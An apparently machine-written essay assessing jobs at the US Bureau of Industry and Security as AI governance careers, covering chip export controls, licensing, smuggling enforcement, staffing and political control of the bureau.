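# Export control jobs at the US Bureau of Industry and Security as AI governance careers

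## What the Bureau of Industry and Security does and who works there

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a small agency inside the US Department of Commerce. It writes, administers and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid sending a listed item abroad, or any item to a listed buyer, without the government's permission. Since October 2022, those rules have covered the most powerful chips for training and running AI models and much of the equipment for making them. BIS has therefore drawn interest from people in compute governance, who want to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power ("compute"). Some of them, and some career advisers, now rate jobs at BIS among the most consequential in US AI governance. How consequential the jobs are depends largely on what the staff do and who makes the final decisions.

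### Legal powers

AI chips are subject to export controls because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The official concern is that advanced semiconductors could help China develop military systems that run on AI, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations were originally based on a 1979 statute. After it lapsed, the government kept them in force under an emergency-powers law until Congress gave them a new legal basis in the 2018 Act.

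The Commerce Control List, the core of the regulations, sorts items into ten categories and describes them in technical terms. An AI chip falls under the strictest entries when its performance passes certain thresholds. Whether a shipment then needs a licence, meaning BIS's permission for that export, depends largely on its destination. Most ordinary commercial goods need no licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

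The 2018 Act also gave BIS a new duty, known by its section number, 1758, to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allowed BIS to restrict what Americans do abroad, such as consulting for a foreign weapons programme, even when nothing is exported. It also gave BIS investigators wider authority, including for border searches and undercover operations.

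An Under Secretary, currently Jeffrey Kessler, heads the bureau. Below the Under Secretary, one assistant secretary runs Export Administration, which drafts the rules and decides licence applications, and another runs Export Enforcement, which investigates violations and checks where goods end up. All three are political appointees who are chosen by the president, confirmed by the Senate, and normally leave with the administration. Most of the people below them are career civil servants, who are hired on merit and stay when the administration changes. A separate office polices foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars, and has little to do with chip exports.

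### Four kinds of work

Rules start in Export Administration, where engineers and analysts study a technology, work out which technical parameters would cover the dangerous versions and exclude the rest, and write the regulatory text. They get advice from committees of industry and academic experts and negotiate the draft with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Act also requires a public comment period for section 1758 controls. A political appointee usually signs the rule. Thea Kendler, then Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, signed the October 2022 chip rule.

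Licensing is also Export Administration's job, and takes up far more of its staff's time. Officers processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, according to GAO, 53% more than in 2013, while the unit went from 217 posts to 218. For each application, the officer writes a recommendation with supporting technical analysis and, often, conditions on the sale. An ordinary licence doesn't need an appointee's signature. According to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by TTNews, the regulations give the Under Secretary a defined role only in appeals, though Kessler has been far more involved in practice.

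The Entity List restricts exports according to the customer. It names foreign companies and other bodies to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses, so exporters have to check it even when the product is ordinary. Both halves of the bureau contribute to the list. Enforcement staff find unreliable buyers through checks abroad, and career staff assemble the evidence for listing them. The End-User Review Committee, made up of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides on changes. Under the regulations, a majority can add a company, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. BIS then publishes the change as a rule signed by a senior official. It added 465 parties in 2023, compared with 185 in 2013.

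Export Enforcement handles the bureau's investigations. Special agents follow up tips and suspicious shipments, and analysts look for patterns in trade records. Officers posted abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a buyer is genuine or whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The bureau made 1,509 of these checks in 2023, covering every kind of controlled good, not just chips. When an investigation is finished, BIS can impose an administrative penalty itself, and the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement signs the settlement order. For criminal charges, agents take their evidence to federal prosecutors, who decide whether to seek an indictment.

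In *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) listed a recent $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over chip-design software. He also said that BIS agents had helped obtain the indictment of three people for diverting servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia, in a scheme worth billions of dollars. Diversion, which means moving a lawfully sold chip to a forbidden buyer or country, is the violation that matters most for AI.

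### One licence application, from filing to decision

When an American company wants to sell AI servers to a data-centre operator in a country where the chips need a licence, it files an application with BIS stating the item, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS registers the application and screens the parties against its watch lists. A licensing officer, who for chips is often an engineer, checks that the company has classified the product correctly. If the buyer is unfamiliar, BIS can ask for an end-use check before going further.

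BIS then sends the case to Defense (the Department of War in some newer BIS notices), State and Energy. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it, or returning it because something is missing or wrong, and can also propose conditions. The regulations give each department 30 days to respond and treat silence as no objection. If everyone agrees, BIS records the decision.

If they disagree, the case climbs a ladder that GAO sets out in four stages:

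1. The Operating Committee hears it. An appointee of the Commerce Secretary chairs the committee, and State, Defense and Energy have seats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA send non-voting members.
2. A department that objects to the chair's decision can take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which meets at assistant-secretary level.
3. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, where the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote.
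4. A department that still objects can appeal to the president.

Career staff do most of the work through the first stage. Political appointees then take over the case, though they still rely on files that career staff prepared.

The regulations require BIS to resolve an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 calendar days of registering it. A decision can take longer because some steps don't count toward the limit, including end-use checks before licensing and requests for assurances from a foreign government. In fiscal 2023, BIS took an average of 38 days per application and approved 85% of applications, according to TTNews, but waits have since grown.

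GAO found some mundane weaknesses. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy can open. Reviewers told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger a formal dispute, because BIS would then have to share what it knew. Defense officials also named seven licences from which they said BIS had dropped conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, saying that the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the deal. Seven licences is a tiny number beside 38,000 a year, and GAO did not trace any harm to them, but the episode shows that whoever writes up the licence at BIS has some say over what it permits, even after four departments have settled the terms.

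### The jobs and how to get one

BIS mostly advertises for experienced people. The notices below are for jobs at grades 13 and 14 of the federal government's 15-grade General Schedule (GS), and the pay is for Washington in 2026. The policy analyst figures are the standard Washington rates for those grades.

| Job | Grade | Annual pay | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| General engineer | GS-13 | $121,785–$197,200 | Engineering, or equivalent training and experience |
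| Export policy analyst | GS-13 or GS-14 | $121,785–$158,322 or $143,913–$187,093 | None |
| Senior export compliance specialist | GS-14 | $143,913–$187,093 | None |
| Criminal investigator | GS-14 | $143,913–$187,093, plus 25% for availability | None |

Of the staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, engineers work most closely with chips. According to one job notice, a GS-14 engineer provides expert analysis of computing chips, advanced computers, cloud services and chipmaking equipment, processes licence applications, and speaks for the bureau at meetings with other departments. A GS-13 notice also lists regular contact with manufacturers and the task of incorporating industry's concerns into new regulations. The pay range in the bureau's *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026) has a ceiling almost $39,000 above that for an analyst of the same grade, presumably because the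 bureau competes with private industry for chip engineers.

Export policy analysts need no technical degree. One GS-14 notice from the Department of Commerce describes fairly routine casework: processing licence applications that involve embargoes or crime-control items, looking up how BIS treated earlier cases, and advising exporters. Another Commerce notice is for a GS-13 post that is arguably more interesting, despite the lower grade, because its holder reviews and coordinates the disputed cases that go up to the Operating Committee. People who want to influence future rules may be better suited to the job in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Analyst* (2026), which is in the Emerging Technology Division, the group that does the analysis behind section 1758 controls.

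On the enforcement side, the compliance specialist in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Senior Export Compliance Specialist Job in Washington, DC* (2026) helps run the programme of officers stationed abroad, including its budgets, procedures and end-use checks. The criminal investigator is a police officer in most respects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Criminal Investigator Job in Washington, DC* (2026) covers surveillance, evidence and work with foreign police. Investigators must carry a firearm, take a medical examination and sign an agreement to move to any of the enforcement office's locations, and they cannot telework. New entrants must normally start before their 37th birthday, with exceptions for some veterans and former federal officers.

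All of these posts require US citizenship and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Applicants also need a year of specialised experience at the level of the grade below, though it need not come from government. For the engineering posts, work on semiconductors or AI systems counts, so someone from a chip company could qualify, but a new graduate almost certainly could not.

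BIS has advertised most of these jobs under direct-hire authority, which lets a manager choose any qualified candidate without the rating, ranking and veterans' preference used in ordinary federal hiring. Applicants must still meet the clearance and experience requirements and go through interviews, and applicants for the GS-13 engineering jobs also take an online test that can last three hours. Outsiders are more likely to have trouble with the timing, since each of the 2026 notices with published dates stayed open for one week.

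### Size and budget

BIS is small for an agency with this remit. GAO counted 585 funded posts in fiscal 2024, of which 52 were vacant, so about 530 people worked there. Export Enforcement had 247 of the posts and Export Administration had 218. Departures then cut the headcount by 101, according to TTNews, and the bureau set out to hire 100 people by July 2026. If it met that target, it now has around 500 staff or a little more. Only some of them work on chips. The same offices also license firearms and aircraft parts, and Export Administration runs the national-security investigations behind many of President Trump's tariffs.

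BIS's new funding is going mainly to enforcement. The bureau had about $191 million in fiscal 2025, a figure implied by Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The administration requested $303 million for 2026, and Congress settled on $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*), 23% more than in 2025. TTNews wrote that most of the increase would pay for "hundreds" of new enforcement roles. The actual number appears to be closer to 50, based on Kessler's figure of 299 enforcement positions for fiscal 2026 and GAO's figure of 247 two years earlier.

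For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the bureau has asked for a large increase, to $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler told the House committee that enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, with 65 officers abroad, up from 25. Export Administration would gain 38 engineers and technical experts, largely to support enforcement cases. A draft bill from November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), would provide $414 million, $36 million less than the bureau requested.

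None of this is law yet, and the 370 extra enforcement posts are only a request until Congress passes a full-year spending bill. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that Congress had not finished the year's spending bills and that agencies were running on a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. The most likely next step was another stopgap, which would generally hold agencies at existing funding levels into February or March 2027.

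## The case that these jobs are unusually consequential

The case for working at BIS multiplies three quantities: how much a decision matters, the chance that one employee's work changes it, and how much of that chance a replacement would not have supplied. The product is the job's marginal impact, meaning the difference one person makes compared with whoever would otherwise hold the post:

marginal impact = V × p × d

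V is the value of getting the decision right, p is the employee's chance of changing it, and d is the share of p that would be lost if the next candidate had the job instead. Suppose an engineer has a 10% chance of getting a loophole closed, and the next candidate would have had a 7% chance. Then p is 0.1, d is 0.3, and hiring the first engineer is worth 3% of V. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. If the decision is very important, 3% of its value is a lot for one career. If p or d is close to zero, the job is worth little however important the agency is.

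### Why compute gives the government a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, including researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the standard argument for a large V. Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centres that use conspicuous amounts of power. It is excludable because a government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms can be copied almost for free. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure what each can do. Its supply chain also depends on very few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines.

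These properties make control feasible, but not necessarily beneficial. The paper also warns that badly designed compute controls can invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power.

BIS administers US export controls on advanced chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, told the government in March 2025 that these controls were the main and perhaps only obstacle to China matching American AI, though IFP was also arguing for a bigger BIS budget. A single BIS rule can affect companies in many countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an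 exemption for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

*The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, makes only a modest case for BIS. It suggests comparing workplaces on five factors: the career capital they offer (skills, contacts and credentials), the importance of the issues, the institution's formal or informal power, the timing of policy opportunities, and personal fit. It cites BIS as an example of formal power. Its conclusion lists Commerce among "especially promising" options, alongside Defense, the White House, Congress, major state governments and well-connected think tanks. The list is long, and Commerce has other AI offices besides BIS.

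In *Technical governance*, 80,000 Hours names BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, as key technical regulatory bodies, and expects many new hardware-focused regulatory jobs in the next few years. But its *AI policy in the US government* says that political appointees tend to have more impact than civil servants, and generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion takes so long. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant experience. Since BIS mostly advertises at GS-13 and GS-14, many of its recruits would qualify for this exception.

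The claim that BIS jobs are among the very best in AI governance is an inference from the bureau's power, its small staff and its shortage of technical skill. It needs evidence that individual employees can change what BIS does. Nothing cited above makes the claim directly. The Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* comes closer, since it tags a BIS engineering post as having direct high impact on an important cause, but a tag on a job board is not much of an assessment.

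### Drafting a chip threshold

The best evidence for a large p comes from the thresholds that decide which chips need a licence for China. The new control in the October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The performance score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

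Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so this change was enough to exempt the A800. Nvidia did the same with its next generation, modifying the H100 to make the H800.

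| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Needed | Needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not needed | Needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Needed | Needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not needed | Needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Not needed until April 2025 |

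It was reasonable to measure interconnect, because training a large model splits the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links waste time. But engineers can work around slow links to some extent, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told a House panel that the government had failed to anticipate how quickly Nvidia could produce the H800, and that China bought large numbers before the rule changed.

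BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger controls. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling the same power from many smaller chips. A second tier of controls covered chips scoring 2,400 or more at moderate density, and chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

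Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just under the thresholds. It also had faster memory than the H100, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35, and the 2023 thresholds didn't cover memory. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference (running a model after training), and IFP estimated that the H20 outperformed the H100 at inference by about 20%. IFP proposed controlling data-centre chips with more than two terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The government restricted the H20 the following month, though the timing doesn't prove that IFP's advice was the reason.

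An engineer who asked in 2022 what would happen if Nvidia slowed the interconnect could have had an enormous effect, if the question had changed the draft. Replacing "and" with a stricter test required no new science, and the omission allowed about a year of legal sales. But someone may have asked, and officials may have accepted the gap to limit the cost to American companies. Allen's account suggests the gap was an oversight, but it doesn't establish who in the government knew what, or whether a junior engineer could have won the argument.

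Later policy decisions can also override a well-drafted threshold. President Trump let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025, and in January 2026 BIS moved the H200, which scores more than three times the original limit, to case-by-case review for China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) covers the January change.

### Stopping a shipment

Enforcement work shows more visibly what individual employees can do. Between October 2024 and May 2025, a Texas businessman named Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty.

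The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Hsu bought the first 60 circuit boards, each designed to hold up to eight chips, by telling the seller, Lenovo, that they were for an American customer. The boards travelled through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong with little trouble. For a second buyer, Hsu ordered 300 boards carrying 2,400 chips and named a Thai AI company as the customer. In February 2025, Hsu tried to export the first 32 of these boards through Atlanta, where BIS agents detained them.

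After the detention, prosecutors say, the group switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared the chips as adapters. In May someone tipped off investigators about a warehouse in New Jersey. BIS sent an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them, and offered the agent a $1 million ransom. After a team inspected the goods, an associate wired the money to a government-controlled account. Smugglers arrived the next day with three lorries, and BIS agents detained the chips again.

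In this case, p looks quite high. Individual agents kept specific chips from leaving the country, and their work helped the authorities seize more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. But the person who supplied the tip may have mattered as much as any agent, and BIS shared the investigation with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The case also qualifies the claim that compute is detectable, because a pallet of chips labelled "adapters" is easier to hide than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

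As for V, the ring dealt in about 7,000 chips, while the independent analyst Lennart Heim told The Wire China that frontier development needs clusters of a hundred thousand or even a million. Heim added that smaller quantities could still go to research institutes or military users. On the day prosecutors announced the case, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. An agent who stops a chip from being exported achieves much less if the government later licenses it.

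### Licences per employee

A simpler argument is that each employee helps make far more national-security decisions than almost anyone at a think tank. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. That is about 140 for each of Export Administration's 218 posts. Nearly a fifth of the staff have since left, which raises the figure to about 170 per remaining employee.

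The arithmetic overstates influence over AI, mainly because most of those applications don't involve AI. Semiconductors are one category among hundreds, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, and TTNews describes many of the licences as routine. The 218 posts also include people who don't process licences. An average counts a decision about a rifle scope the same as one about a data centre full of Nvidia servers, and GAO noted that BIS's workload counts don't show how much time or how many people each activity takes.

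Several people also have a say in each application, so the same decision would be counted in each person's total. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) tried a similar calculation, dividing the federal budget by the number of officials at each level, and warned that the method probably greatly overestimates the influence of junior staff. The same surely applies to licences. An officer who handles three large chip applications a year may have more influence than one who clears 300 ordinary ones, and the average wouldn't show this.

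### Would a replacement do just as well?

Supporters argue that a qualified applicant who turned down a BIS job would be hard to replace, because few people have the necessary skills. 80,000 Hours says that technical governance has far more vacancies than qualified candidates, partly because AI companies pay much more. Grunewald and Hammond wrote in *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) that BIS needed people who understood both the chip supply chain and China's economy, but had only two Mandarin speakers. TTNews reported that the bureau has since lost the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers.

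Think tanks that support the controls generally describe BIS as badly short of resources. IFP calls it chronically underfunded and understaffed. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that BIS's enforcement budget fell in real terms even as the work grew, and estimates that smugglers' profits in just three reported cases were more than double that budget. But GAO's figures show that funding for the whole bureau rose by 52% after inflation between fiscal 2013 and 2024, although more than half of the new posts went to the supply-chain office, which has little to do with chip exports.

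The person BIS would otherwise hire is likely to be worse only if good applicants are scarce, though, and a small budget doesn't show that they are. BIS had few vacancies in fiscal 2024, so it could evidently find people, but it is harder to tell whether they had the right skills. BIS last did a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. GAO recommended a new one and Commerce agreed, but in December 2025 Commerce told GAO that it planned no further response. The bureau's budget request for 2026 included $6 million for specialised engineers and technical experts, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which suggests that its leaders see a skills gap.

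The value of d therefore probably varies a lot between jobs. It should be highest for an engineer who knows how AI chips work in large clusters, because BIS might otherwise hire a capable engineer from another field who would miss the significance of memory bandwidth. It is likely lower for a general export policy analyst job, which has many more plausible applicants. Criminal investigators fall between the two, since federal law enforcement has plenty of trained agents but few who know the server trade.

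Replaceability also matters less while BIS is short of staff. If it has funded posts it can't fill, a new recruit adds to the staff without displacing anyone. If good applicants outnumber posts, the recruit contributes only the difference between their work and what the next-best candidate would have done, and that candidate may do useful work elsewhere.

An inexperienced official could also make things worse. 80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than on most other governance paths, partly because a bad policy is harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report. At BIS, the risk is greatest in drafting rules. Three other departments may catch an officer's mistake on a licence, but a flaw in a rule can persist, as the interconnect loophole did for a year. A rule that is too strict could block harmless sales and push buyers towards foreign suppliers.

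Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had more often done good by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by making remarkable things happen. Stopping such policies favours people who know enough to recognise a bad draft. BIS demands specialised experience, which helps, but someone who has spent ten years designing chips may still know very little about trade law or how companies respond to it.

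### Compared with other employers

A BIS job also has to be better than the person's alternatives. For someone interested in chip policy, these are mainly the White House, Congress, think tanks and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests AI models.

| Employer | Power over chip exports | Getting in | Pay | Later options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Drafts rules, decides licences, investigates violations | Citizenship, clearance and specialised experience | Up to $197,200 for a GS-13 engineer | Other cleared government work, corporate compliance |
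| White House | Sets priorities and directs agencies | Usually years of experience and good contacts | Government scales | Senior posts in agencies and think tanks |
| Congress | Writes laws and sets BIS's budget | Few formal credentials, but usually a party affiliation | Low for junior staff | Valued across Washington |
| CAISI | Technical advice only | Technical AI skills | High for government | Model testing in companies and at auditors |
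| Think tanks | Persuasion only | Research and writing, some posts open to non-citizens | Below AI companies | Congress and political appointments |

Of the alternatives to BIS, the White House is the most likely to offer more influence. When the remote-access rule came out in November, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's security staff. So for one of the year's most important chip rules, the drafting power that makes BIS attractive lay largely outside BIS, though its employees still have to process the resulting licences and investigate evasion. White House influence also isn't stable. A year earlier, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that the NSC, which used to drive export control policy, was among the bodies that had lost much of their technical expertise. White House jobs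 are also short, exhausting and hard to get.

Congress offers the quickest route for people near the start of their careers. A capable staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, according to 80,000 Hours, and appropriations staff help decide how many people BIS can hire. But single-issue bills rarely pass, and most staffers must cover many subjects. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips through the cloud. The executive branch dealt with the same problem by issuing a rule.

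CAISI suits machine-learning specialists better than BIS does. IFP praised the flexible hiring and relatively high pay at CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, and suggested that the institute's staff could advise on the technical parameters in export controls, which would let them influence thresholds without joining BIS. But CNAS (2025) described CAISI's technical staff as one of several government resources that remain underused in chip enforcement.

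Think tanks have no legal power and only sporadic influence, but an outsider can publish an idea such as the memory-bandwidth threshold without waiting for permission. Think tanks also give junior people time to build expertise and contacts. For a recent graduate, a think tank or a congressional office is usually a better place to start. BIS is most attractive to an experienced chip engineer who is a US citizen, can accept a government salary, and would rather work out the details of a rule than campaign for one.

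## How much career staff can change under political leadership

Sceptics of BIS jobs can accept that chip controls matter and still doubt that a GS-13 engineer has much say over them. The Export Control Reform Act gives its powers to the president and the Commerce Secretary, and BIS staff have only the powers those officials delegate. If the president, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Kessler make every important decision themselves, the outcome matters a lot but an employee's chance of changing it is close to zero. Events since January 2025 have made this objection much stronger.

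### Control over licences

Soon after the Trump administration took office, licensing officers were told to stop processing applications. The pause lasted months and was still in effect in March 2025, according to TTNews, which relied on a person familiar with the matter and on photographs of an officer's operating procedures.

Several people told the same reporters that Kessler has since insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, and that he now has an IT system that lets him block any licence. They also said Lutnick often demands the final say and has held up everything from chip licences to staff travel. When companies complain about delays, Kessler reportedly tells them to call him to get a licence approved.

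A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false, but agreed that the administration had taken more control of BIS's work. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the closer scrutiny as deliberate, saying that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions with serious security implications were over. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the extra control caused delays.

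Waits did get longer. In a letter to Lutnick and Kessler that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, put the average for 2025 at 62 days. Two other figures are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Average wait | Period | Applications covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | Fiscal 2023 | All | BIS annual report |
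| 62 days | 2025 | All | Warren's letter |
| 76 days | First half of 2025 | Chip-industry exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | Semiconductor Industry Association, in TTNews |

The 76-day figure comes from the association's members, not from BIS. The person familiar with the bureau said chip exports to allies need a licence only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so these cases may be harder than average.

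BIS also processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025. The same person attributed this partly to a 15% fall in applications and partly to a 43-day government shutdown. Those two causes could explain the whole drop, since the shutdown took up about 12% of the year and 0.85 × 0.88 is roughly 0.75. But this calculation favours the administration, because it assumes that BIS processed nothing during the shutdown and that the shutdown caused none of the fall in applications.

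The explanation accounts less well for the waits. The shutdown began in October, after the period covered by the 76-day average, and fewer applications should have shortened the queue. The pause, the loss of staff and the closer review are more likely causes, though the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Departures

BIS's headcount has fallen by 19% since 2024, and turnover has been greater at the top of Export Administration. Ten of its 12 most senior posts changed hands between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and some had three leaders in that time. At least 13 officials at the level of division director or above retired, resigned or lost their jobs. Nine of them had worked at BIS for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties. An office that handled export-control policy with allies had no staff.

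New political appointees are normal after an election, but career directors are supposed to provide continuity between administrations. One attraction of a civil service job is that the holder can outlast an unsympathetic boss, yet many senior people at BIS have recently left. A person familiar with the bureau told TTNews that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs, which may be true of some.

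### Rules and trade deals

A company on the Entity List could still buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. In autumn 2025 Kessler championed the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Career staff had reportedly warned him that it would be hard to implement. Days later China announced a broad programme to limit American access to rare-earth magnets, citing the rule as part of its justification. In November BIS suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi.

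The person familiar with the bureau disputed this account, including the staff warning. If the account is accurate, career staff could neither delay the rule nor keep it in force once it became something to trade away. Listening to them might not have prevented China's response, because their reported warning was about implementation, not retaliation.

Additions to the Entity List also slowed sharply. Warren cited a June 2026 Reuters report that the US had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 firms deemed security risks. She wrote in one passage that BIS had refused to add the companies, and in another that the administration had blocked BIS from adding them. If the administration overruled BIS, employees may have prepared good cases that didn't lead to listings.

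Warren's figures for 2026 are inconsistent too. She wrote that BIS had added nobody since 9 October 2025, then asked why it had made only four additions in 2026. She also counted four BIS updates in 2026 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the "four additions" are probably those updates, mislabelled. Whether the total was zero or four, it was far below the 465 additions in 2023.

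Nvidia's sales of H20 and H200 chips to China are the clearest cases of presidential control. In July 2025, about three months after it began requiring licences for the H20, the government assured Nvidia that it would grant them, although the chip's specifications hadn't changed. In August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

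BIS put the H200 decision into regulations the following month. The president alone decided whether to sell the chips at all, but someone still had to write the conditions. The January rule set upper limits on a chip's performance and memory bandwidth and required independent testing. An engineer could plausibly have influenced those details, which affect how much computing power China can buy.

### The Nvidia smuggling investigations

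Enforcement may be open to political interference, although it should be better protected because investigators follow evidence and prosecutors take the criminal cases to court. In November and December 2026, current and former officials, most of them unnamed, alleged that Commerce's leaders had impeded investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling. The department denies the allegations.

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. In a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

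*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less flattering version from the New York Times. The details are more ambiguous than the headline, which implies that the lawyer's intervention stopped the investigation. The timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites an unnamed Commerce official, who said that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025 and told them Kessler had given the company permission to get in touch. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later that year, reportedly because the Justice Department asked it to.

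On this account, a company under scrutiny had unusual access to the head of the bureau, but his written instruction was proper and career staff turned the company down. The order of events doesn't show that Nvidia's approach caused the pause.

The delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List is harder to explain. Commerce listed the company on 23 November, nearly a year and a half after the inspection, according to Barber's *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, War, State and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case*, 2026).

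With State, War and Treasury in favour, the End-User Review Committee should have been able to reach the majority it needed, at least if Treasury had a vote. If Bessent is right, Commerce could in practice delay a listing that most of the other departments wanted. Commerce may have had a legitimate reason to wait, such as protecting the criminal case, although Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025.

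A broader allegation followed on 3 December in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce." CBS reported that Commerce investigators were so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to their counterparts at the FBI.

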